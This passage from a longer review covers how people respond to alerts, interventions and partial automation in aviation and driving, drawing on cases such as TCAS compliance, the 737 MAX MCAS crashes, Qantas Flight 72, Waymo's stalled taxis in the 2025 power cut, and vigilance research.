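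The false-alert rate was far higher in a conventional system covering upper airspace in West Africa. In Diack, Blundell and Li's *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023 and found that only two were valid. In 229 cases the system had failed to merge an aircraft's radar and broadcast positions, so it treated one aircraft as two in the same place. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were far enough apart, and some of these occurred because controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record before it left the airspace.

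Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said false alerts harmed their situation awareness. Seven said they usually just suppressed the alerts, while the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. These were yes-or-no answers about habits, and nobody timed the controllers' responses. There were only two valid alerts in eleven months, so timing the responses would not have revealed much.

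The two cases are easier to reconcile when we consider how much effort a check takes. A controller already has the traffic on screen and can often see at a glance that an alert concerns a duplicate label or a conflict already solved. In the West African system about 0.6% of alerts were valid, so by the rule above a check is worthwhile if missing a real conflict is more than about 160 times as bad as having to make the check, which it surely is. The 19 controllers who looked at each alert acted sensibly, and the seven who suppressed them took a risk that was not justified under the rule.

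Experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler reviews, support this explanation. In a simulated chemical plant, participants who could not verify alarms ignored many of them when few were true. When participants could verify alarms, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more work. But when the researchers made the other task harder, participants went back to ignoring alarms. The reassuring US result may therefore depend on controllers having time to check, and average radar data would not show what happens in the busiest few minutes.

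Controllers' responses also depend on what is at stake. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, cite an estimate that 91% of minimum-altitude warnings in en-route airspace needed no intervention, a much larger share than for conflict alerts. Controllers nevertheless tend to treat the altitude warnings as more urgent and respond to them faster, which is the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect alone would predict.

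False alarms can do harm that does not appear in response times to the same alarm. Ruskin and colleagues describe experiments in which people using up to eight aids quickly lost trust in all of them after one made errors, even though the others were perfect. The West African controllers had more than eleven kinds of alarm, and Diack and colleagues report that the others worked accurately. The survey did not cover whether distrust had spread to them. People may also stop using an aid, as when some drivers switch off a warning system.

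### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance instructions

A pilot who receives a resolution advisory from TCAS has much less opportunity to check. The system allows for a five-second delay before the pilot responds, and crews are supposed to comply unless they believe doing so would be dangerous or, in the United States, can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, analysed European radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified 38% of TCAS advisories as followed. Pilots did not follow, or flew opposite to, another 58%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, reports that pilots flew opposite to 34% of advisories. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), separates responses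 by type of instruction and by time. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, compliance with climb and descend instructions never exceeded 30%, and opposite reactions to them reached 22%.

Timing explains part of this. The researchers assessed responses 8 and 12 seconds after the advisory. TCAS assumes that pilots wait 5 seconds and then accelerate at 0.25 g. From level flight, they would need about 3 more seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, so even a pilot who responded exactly as TCAS assumes would only just have complied at 8 seconds. At 12 seconds the results were markedly better, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

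*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites older figures from a US study of how pilots responded to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. In 64% of cases the aircraft moved the right way, but less promptly or less strongly than instructed. In 23% it moved the opposite way, sometimes perhaps because pilots were flying by sight. The paper attributes these responses to a high rate of false alarms combined with pilots' own priorities. False alarms are a plausible reason for pilots to hesitate, since TCAS often issues instructions during normal, safe procedures. They explain opposite manoeuvres less well, because a pilot who dismissed the advisory would presumably carry on as before. Some of those pilots may have been continuing a climb or descent already under way, and others may have misread an instruction they seldom see. IFATCA describes advisories as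 rare and asks for recurrent training, which would help with confusion but do little to change pilots' justified doubts about the advisories.

The radar data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Eurocontrol admitted, according to FlightGlobal, that its study was poorly suited to judging the effect on safety. The data do show that designers cannot assume full compliance when estimating how much protection a system provides. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how the designers of ACAS X, the family of successors to TCAS, set out to balance safety against nuisance alerts from the start. Fewer unnecessary instructions might improve compliance, but this has yet to be shown in service.

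### What an interruption costs

An alert takes attention even when the operator handles it correctly. The operator has to leave the current task, work out what the alert refers to, deal with it and go back. Psychologists use the term "resumption lag" for the delay between finishing with the interruption and taking the next step in the original task. During this time the operator has to remember where the task stood, and in a control room the situation has usually changed. An air traffic controller interrupted while planning a sequence of arrivals returns to find that the aircraft have moved. An operator who resumes at the wrong point may repeat or skip a step, or forget a call they had meant to make.

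These drawbacks help explain why experiments disagree about how false alarms affect concurrent work. Wickens and Colcombe point out that lowering the alert threshold both helps and hinders the operator's other task. The system misses fewer events, so the operator can safely stop watching the monitored display, but more alarms interrupt the other task. Which effect is larger will depend on how many extra alarms there are and how long each one takes to dismiss.

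An alert may still disrupt operators after they learn that it is usually irrelevant. Ruskin and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant sound disrupts attention and people's memory for things they intend to do, and that this disruption does not fade with repetition. They report that US towers and approach facilities use audible alerts, while the en-route system relies on flashing symbols, which may be another reason false alerts did so little visible harm in the en-route radar data. Visual alerts can also prompt equally fast responses. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots responded as quickly when the border of the traffic display lit up as when a voice announced the conflict.

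Operators can also lose less time to switching between tasks by checking alarms less often. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students a tracking task and an aid that looked for threats in photographs. To inspect the photographs themselves, the students had to leave the tracking display, and each switch had a half-second delay. About 70% of the aid's alarms were true. Between the first and last quarters of the experiment, the share of alarms that students followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%. Their average tracking score rose from 156 to 202, while their detection score stayed at about 100.

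Few of the students were near the 54% average. By the end, roughly 15 followed more than 90% of alarms without checking them, and a similar number followed fewer than 10% unchecked, either because they checked nearly every alarm or because they ignored it. Following alarms unchecked was a good way to earn points in the laboratory, but in a job where the rare false instruction is dangerous, it would be misuse, and the designers would have encouraged it by making checks inconvenient.

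### Requests for confirmation during a power cut

Some systems interrupt people for a decision, and the work stops until someone answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The taxis use AI to drive and can send requests for help to remote staff.

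According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats an unlit signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests a confirmation check. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests spiked. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

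A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Waymo gave no figures for staff, requests or waiting times, so the numbers in this example are invented. Ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 20 a minute. If vehicles send 15 requests a minute, the staff keep up. If an outage doubles that to 30, the backlog grows by ten requests every minute. After 12 minutes, 120 requests are waiting and a new one waits six minutes, even though each still takes only 30 seconds to answer. Grid control rooms face a similar problem when one fault sets off a flood of alarms.

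A request rate that is reasonable for each vehicle can therefore be over-intrusive for the fleet, because an outage makes many vehicles uncertain at once. The order in which staff answer requests also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

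Waymo responded by giving the vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This in effect raises the threshold for asking staff, which should shorten the queue but removes a human check on any crossing the software misjudges. Waymo did not report how often its staff had overruled a vehicle at a dark signal, so readers cannot judge how many of the requests were unnecessary.

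## Automation that intervenes on the controls

A false alarm takes up an operator's attention, but the vehicle stays on the path the operator chose. When automation wrongly steers or brakes, the operator has to notice the intervention, work out what is causing it and counter it while the vehicle is still moving. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in every second this takes.

Designers should therefore require stronger evidence for an intervention than for a warning. Under the rule for alert thresholds, a warning can be worthwhile when the probability of a hazard is only about 1 in 1,000. If a needless intervention does a tenth as much harm as a miss, the same rule justifies intervening only when the probability is above 1 in 11.

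A higher threshold does not protect against false data. In two well-documented cases, conventional automation pushed an airliner's nose down because of wrong readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, whose engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack.

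Boeing offset this tendency with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and that a high reading from a single sensor could trigger it. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

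On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. During take-off the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly in the last few cases.

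A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They also worked through three checklists.

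Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But disconnecting MCAS did not undo the trim it had already applied, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

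Boeing had made four assumptions about how pilots would respond:

- They would readily recognise an unwanted input and could override it with normal control movements, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, and the procedure for that included using the cutout switches. But MCAS acted in bursts with pauses between them, which may have made it harder to recognise as a runaway stabiliser.

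Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded, but engineers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. They did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or with airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and therefore has less demanding safety requirements.

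The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect them. The NTSB relied on preliminary findings and, as its chairman pointed out, did not analyse the pilots' actions. Its report is therefore stronger evidence of the gap in testing than of why each crew acted as it did.

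The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had noted that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design.

### Qantas Flight 72

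On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet. Its flight control computers provided flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude even if the pilot's inputs would take it outside them. Unlike MCAS, the computers compared angle-of-attack data from three separate units.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how false data got past this check. The computers normally averaged the values from the first two units. If either value differed greatly from those of the other two units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked well for a single error, but not for repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which one faulty unit produced.

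The crew had about two minutes of confusing alerts before the aircraft dived. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received brief warnings for both stall and overspeed. The captain recognised that some readings were unreliable and flew using the standby instruments and the first officer's display. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls.

Then the computers commanded the nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before it began to return to its assigned altitude. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again, less severely, and the sidestick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The alerts kept sounding, and the crew told investigators that being unable to silence them was a major distraction.

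At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The ATSB described the pilots' response as timely and appropriate. A quicker response would hardly have helped, because the sidestick was not working while people were being thrown around.

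Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the design in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure. Airbus later redesigned the software. The accident happened even though the system compared three sources and the captain responded as a designer would hope, so neither redundancy nor a well-trained pilot fully protects against a mistaken intervention.

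### Which systems drivers switch off

Car drivers can often avoid unwanted interventions by turning the system off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has measured how often they do this by checking the settings of cars that owners bring to dealers for servicing. This is more reliable than asking people, although the samples come from a few areas and include only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. The studies don't separate conventional systems from those that use machine learning.

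| Cars observed | System | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Hondas, in an early study | Lane departure warning | About 33% |
| Nine makes, reported in 2017 | Any lane system | 51% |
| Nine makes, reported in 2017 | Lane warning by vibration | 54% |
| Nine makes, reported in 2017 | Lane warning by sound | 46% |
| Six makes, 2023 | Any lane system | 87% |
| Six makes, 2023 | Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
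| Six makes, 2023 | Visual speed warning | 71% |
| Six makes, 2023 | Audible speed warning | 14% |

The first four rows come from IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), and the rest from Cox, Reagan and Cicchino's *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2025). Lane warnings can go off often during safe, ordinary driving. The 2017 researchers thought beeps annoyed people more than vibrations did.

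In both of the larger studies, drivers were more likely to leave a lane system on if it could steer the car back than if it could only warn them. So drivers' objections do not simply increase with how much the automation does. Perhaps drivers mind a small correction near the edge of the lane less than a noise after which they have to correct the steering themselves.

The systems changed between the two studies, so the rise from 51% to 87% does not show that drivers came to like the same ones. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that only 1% of the cars in the newer study had warning-only systems, which had been the most common type in the earlier one. Four of the six manufacturers mainly used vibration or let drivers choose it, and activation was much lower in cars from the other two. A little over half the cars required drivers to go through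 a menu to turn the system off, instead of pressing a button. In 2017 only one model, the Volvo XC90, required this, and 86% of its owners had the system on. Some drivers presumably still dislike their lane system but have never looked for the setting that turns it off.

In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, 87% of nearly 3,500 owners surveyed said they kept Subaru's attention alerts on for most or all drives. This figure cannot be compared directly with the observed rates for lane systems, because the owners were reporting their own habits and the system monitors the driver and gives alerts without intervening on the controls.

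Switching systems off reduces their benefit. An IIHS study of police-reported crashes found that lane departure warning reduced relevant crashes by 11% and relevant crashes with injuries by 21%. Earlier studies had found larger effects, and the researcher estimated that the new results would have matched them if every driver had left the warning on. Audible speed warnings reduce speeding, according to Cox and colleagues, but visual warnings were on in five times as large a share of cars. If that difference held across all cars, an audible warning would have to prevent five times as much speeding in each car where it was on to match the overall benefit of a visual one.

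There is still a case for intervening instead of warning, because an incapacitated driver may not respond to any warning. In 34% of the 631 lane-drift crashes that IIHS researchers examined, the driver was asleep, ill or otherwise physically incapacitated. Steering the car back into its lane gains time, but a person or an automated system still has to take control afterwards.

### European rules and ratings

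European law requires some of the systems that drivers have tended to switch off. Under rules the EU introduced in 2019, new models from 2022 and all newly registered cars from 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance and emergency lane keeping, according to Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*. Speed assistance uses cameras, maps or both to find the limit. According to the IIHS, the system must at least give a visual alert followed by a sound or vibration. In the US study, few drivers kept audible speed warnings on, although the European designs may differ.

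In 2026, Euro NCAP, an independent body that rates the safety of new cars, began scoring how tolerable these systems are. When it announced the change, Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions and said it would judge assistance in real driving as well as on the test track. For lane systems, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) assigns five of the 15 points for single-vehicle situations to driver acceptance.

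Two of the five points depend on how the car behaves when it intervenes. Testers drive at 70 km/h, let the car drift towards a solid line at 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, and measure how much force it takes to override the steering. They also record how abruptly the wheel turns and what path the car follows afterwards. The other three points are for using a driver-monitoring camera to make the system intervene sooner when the driver is distracted and hold back when the driver is attentive.

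This link makes sense because an attentive driver who crosses a line probably means to, so an intervention is more likely to be a nuisance, while a distracted driver is more likely to be drifting by accident. The car can therefore intervene less often without missing as many real departures, if the camera measures attention correctly. Euro NCAP also allows systems designed to distinguish deliberate lane changes from accidental ones, for the same reason.

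With speed assistance, even a gentle warning is annoying if the system has the wrong limit. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* notes that too high a figure can be dangerous and too low a figure frustrates drivers. Until 2025, Euro NCAP checked accuracy on a route of only 100 km, and it has since made its road tests much more extensive. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) welcomes this change but calls on the EU to use the new standards as a model for the law, since manufacturers do not have to seek a good rating.

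Euro NCAP's new ratings apply only to cars tested since January 2026, so it is too early to tell from crashes or dealership observations whether drivers leave the systems on more often. The high activation rates in the 2023 study came from American cars built before the change, so the new scoring cannot explain them. Autocar reported in May that features that adapt to individual drivers should arrive by the end of the decade.

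### Sharing the steering wheel

Lane-keeping systems that apply a force to the wheel while the driver holds it are a form of shared control. In traded control, either the driver or the automation performs the task at any one time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debated which is better for cars that still need a human driver. Their article grew out of ten years of classroom debates, with Abbink defending shared control, de Winter defending traded control and Petermeijer looking for common ground.

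When both apply force to the wheel, the steering torque, or turning force, is the sum of the two:

T = T(driver) + T(system).

Suppose a driver needs a torque of 2 newton-metres to the left to steer around a cyclist. If the system supplies 1.5 newton-metres in the same direction, the driver has to add only 0.5. If it instead applies 1.5 to the right to keep the car in the middle of the lane, the driver has to apply 3.5. That is seven times as much torque as when the system helps, and 75% more than with no assistance at all. A driver who still applied only 0.5 would steer right, towards the cyclist.

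Average effort can hide this problem. Let S be the strength of the system's pull and p the share of such manoeuvres in which it pulls the wrong way. The driver's average torque is then

(1 − p)(T − S) + p(T + S) = T − S(1 − 2p).

With conflicts in 10% of manoeuvres, the driver applies an average of 0.8 newton-metres, well below the 2 needed to steer unaided. The driver saves effort overall but needs the most force when avoiding something the system has not taken into account. A stronger system saves more effort when it is right, but the driver needs more force to override its errors.

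Abbink argued that feeling these forces keeps drivers involved. They can correct the system without switching it off, and they learn its limits by feel. In a simulator study that both sides cited, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering drove off.

De Winter replied that such failures are rare and that the everyday benefits are small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out some of the safety gain. In a survey, drivers of commercially available cars rated lane-keeping assistance lower on trust than adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort. Some shared systems need status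 lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, and one study found that such a system increased workload compared with manual driving.

De Winter's best evidence concerned emergencies. In another simulator experiment, automation steered around a pedestrian, and drivers sometimes interfered when they could influence the wheel. De Winter estimated how many collisions would result from 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 99% of them and steered into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. There would be 10 collisions with full automation, where the driver's wheel is disconnected, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Full automation would still cause fewer collisions than sharing even if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

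This calculation includes only real emergencies, which are a tiny fraction of driving. A system that occasionally swerved needlessly would cause more collisions, and drivers with a disconnected wheel could not prevent them. If there were one needless swerve for every ten real emergencies, 1,000 emergencies would come with 100 needless swerves. Full automation could then lose its advantage, depending on how many of those swerves hit something and how many drivers with shared control could stop them. A fair comparison needs the rate of false interventions per hour of driving, which the experiment could not provide.

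On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control using the same steering software, which guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control had to push against the wheel but could leave the system on, and they preferred this. The result supports Abbink's claim about correcting errors, but it comes from one situation and is weak evidence about long drives, in which people might keep their hands on the wheel and stop thinking about the road.

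De Winter and colleagues proposed choosing between traded and shared control according to the driving environment. They favour traded control where the road is predictable and the car can warn the driver well before handing back control, and shared control where the automation's limits are hard to predict and the driver may have to correct it at once. They suggest that neither may work in the most complex traffic. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the performance curves they drew to illustrate it are not based on data, and few experiments have compared the two kinds of control directly.

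### Intervening late and rarely

Emergency braking avoids most of these conflicts by engaging only when the driver has almost no time left to act. De Winter and colleagues give the example of 0.8 seconds before a collision. Emergency braking seldom interrupts normal driving, and drivers are unlikely to keep their foot on the accelerator expecting it to stop the car. This probably helps explain why so many drivers leave it on, although some cars do not let them turn it off.

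Waiting has a cost. If a car is closing on an obstacle at speed v with time t left, it has a distance of vt in which to brake. At a deceleration a it needs v²/2a, so it can stop in time only if

v ≤ 2at.

If a car starts braking hard, at 9 metres per second squared, when it is 0.8 seconds from hitting a stationary obstacle, it can stop in time only from speeds up to about 52 km/h, even if the brakes respond instantly. A car travelling at 80 km/h would still hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h, with almost two-thirds of the impact energy removed. Engineers could prevent that collision by triggering the brakes sooner, but this would cause more false activations.

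Cars sometimes brake automatically when nothing is in the way. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator opened investigations into unexpected braking in Tesla and Honda cars after hundreds of complaints. Complaints can reveal a defect but not how often it occurs, because many drivers never report it and some may not have seen what the car was braking for. In a study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people using driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control also reported that their cars braked with no vehicle ahead. Unlike a false collision warning, which the driver can check by looking at the road, false braking forces the driver behind to react.

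The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows the same principle in fighter aircraft. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It is conventional automation with no machine learning, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

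The system's designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", putting its purpose last. To avoid nuisance activations, it acts only after the point at which a pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose can finish the manoeuvre undisturbed. Waiting also provides better evidence that intervention is needed, because a pilot who has done nothing by then is probably disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

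The manoeuvre is always the same, which makes it easy for pilots to recognise, and checks in the hardware and software guard against false commands. The designers had reason to be cautious, since a pilot in one study of trust in this kind of automatic system said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The count of lives saved excludes any harm from unwanted activations, but it is more convincing than most estimates of safety benefits because each of these aircraft was about to hit the ground.

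Lane-keeping systems cannot so easily follow this rule of intervening only at the last moment. Drivers deliberately cross lane markings on most journeys, whereas pilots almost never mean to fly into the ground. If a lane-keeping system intervenes that late, the car may also already be in the next lane.

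## Passive monitoring and the loss of attention

With partial automation, a car steers, accelerates and brakes to stay in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has little to do except watch, but must supervise the system constantly and take over when it cannot cope. As Bainbridge noted, people struggle to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. Psychologists have explained this in three main ways, which lead to different predictions about when monitoring will fail.

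### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The oldest explanation is that attention declines over time. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators were missing submarines. In an experiment published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many think sustained watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover, partly on the evidence that people often rate such tasks as high in workload.

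In 2002 Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. An underloaded driver would have less attention to draw on if something suddenly went wrong. In their simulator, people drove manually, with automated speed control, with automated steering or with both. When they had time, they also compared pairs of rotated figures on a side display. Young and Stanton divided each driver's number of correct answers by the time spent looking at the figures. This ratio fell as the car did more of the driving, which they took as a sign of reduced capacity. But drivers with time to spare could have looked at each pair for longer, which would also have lowered the ratio.

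Operators may also have good reasons to look elsewhere. Suppose an operator checks a machine every T hours and each check costs c in lost time. The machine fails λ times an hour on average, and a failure does harm at a rate of D for each hour it goes unnoticed. Checks then cost c/T an hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so late detection costs λDT/2 an hour. The total is lowest when

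T = √(2c / (λD)).

If engineers make failures 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, and so does the average time before the operator notices a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency unless the operator was checking less often than an ideal monitor would. The formula for the best interval assumes, however, that harm builds up steadily. When a car approaches a stopped vehicle, all the harm comes within seconds, and a driver who checks at longer intervals may have no chance to react.

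If attention wears out, monitoring should start well and get worse, even when the operator has no other task. If attentional capacity shrinks, this would affect even operators looking straight at the display, and a little extra work might help them. If operators divide their attention sensibly, they should monitor well when they have no other task and check more often when they find that the automation is unreliable.

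### Constant and variable reliability

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested some of these predictions in 1993 with conventional automation. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 people without flying experience kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any the software missed. The software always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

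Participants whose software alternated between higher and lower reliability detected 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose software had constant reliability. Average reliability was the same for the two groups, so the variation caused the difference, which appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected nearly all the faults the software missed, whether its reliability was constant or not.

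The second result suggests that competition between tasks mattered more than the passage of time, at least in sessions this short. It fits the idea that people direct their attention where they think it is needed. It is harder to explain why the constant-reliability groups together caught only a third of the faults the software missed, since the software in one group missed almost half of all faults and those participants had good reason to check it. Perhaps they had not worked out how unreliable it was, or the tracking task felt more urgent because its errors were always visible. Even the better version missed 12 faults an hour, far more than any autopilot in service, so the detection rates do not apply to real flight decks.

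Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency (poor monitoring of automation that people consider reliable) occurs mainly when manual tasks compete for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and practice alone does not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it (an error of omission) or follow the aid's wrong advice (an error of commission). Instructions did not reliably prevent these errors, and both teams and individuals made them. In some experiments, people followed a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the data that contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that these people had looked at the data without fully taking them in, so measuring where operators look may overestimate how well they are monitoring.

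### What happens in partially automated cars

De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, combined self-rated workload from 32 studies. On a scale from 0 to 100, workload averaged 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance while the driver steers, and 22.7 when the car handled both speed and steering. In 12 studies that gave drivers a task on an in-car display, those with adaptive cruise control completed 12% more than manual drivers, and those with both functions automated completed 161% more than manual drivers. Drivers who steer by hand have to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds, so automating the steering frees far more visual attention than automating the speed.

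That review covered any system that controlled both speed and steering, including simulated cars whose drivers did not have to watch the road continuously. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) included only systems that the driver must supervise. It analysed 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total, and used physiological and behavioural measures as well as ratings. Neither review separated conventional systems from those that use machine learning. The table gives the 2025 results in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

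| Measure | Partial automation compared with manual driving | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | No clear difference | 0.04 |
| Drivers' ratings, with a side task in both modes | Lower | 0.58 |
| Drivers' ratings, no side task | No clear difference | 0.06 |
| Heart rate, brain activity and similar signals | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Behavioural tests, mostly reaction times | Slightly higher workload | 0.13 |
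| Looking away from the road and mirrors | More | 0.51 |
| Side tasks, in simulators | More | 0.76 |
| Side tasks, on real roads | No clear difference | 0.11 |

Workload therefore falls in the ratings of drivers who also have a side task, stays level on physiological measures, and rises slightly in behavioural tests. In most of these tests, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and researchers usually take slow responses as a sign of high workload. The rise is hard to interpret because, as Vasta and Biondi point out, drivers with too little to do may also respond slowly. Experience also seems to matter. In one road study that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, drivers used to partial automation found it less demanding than manual driving, while newcomers rated the two about the same.

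The most secure finding is that drivers look away from the road more, since the review found no sign of publication bias in the glance data. It did find signs of bias in the data on workload and side tasks, and the large effect on side tasks in simulators comes from only three samples. Studies disagree about how drivers change over the course of a drive. Three found that reaction times rose faster during partially automated drives than during manual ones, which would fit a decline in vigilance, but others reported signs of falling workload later in the drive.

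Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around or pick up a phone to relieve the boredom of supervising. If so, equal workload does not mean equal attention to the road, because drivers may replace the work of steering with something unrelated to driving. This may also explain why de Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve or worsen situation awareness. Drivers using automation noticed more than manual drivers when researchers had motivated or told them to look for objects around them, but less when they did something unrelated to driving.

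Naturalistic studies, which record people's everyday driving, have had mixed results. In one that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, 19 drivers took more and longer glances away from the road when automation was active. They did no more side tasks overall, but they were more likely to browse on their phones. In another, which lasted four weeks, ten drivers handled their phones more with automation, but only in the later part of the study. In a third, with 30 drivers, people did fewer side tasks when they could choose whether to use automation than when researchers told them which mode to use. Free choice makes the results more realistic but complicates the comparison with manual driving, because drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy and might have looked away more on those roads anyway.

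### Underload in train and tram cabs

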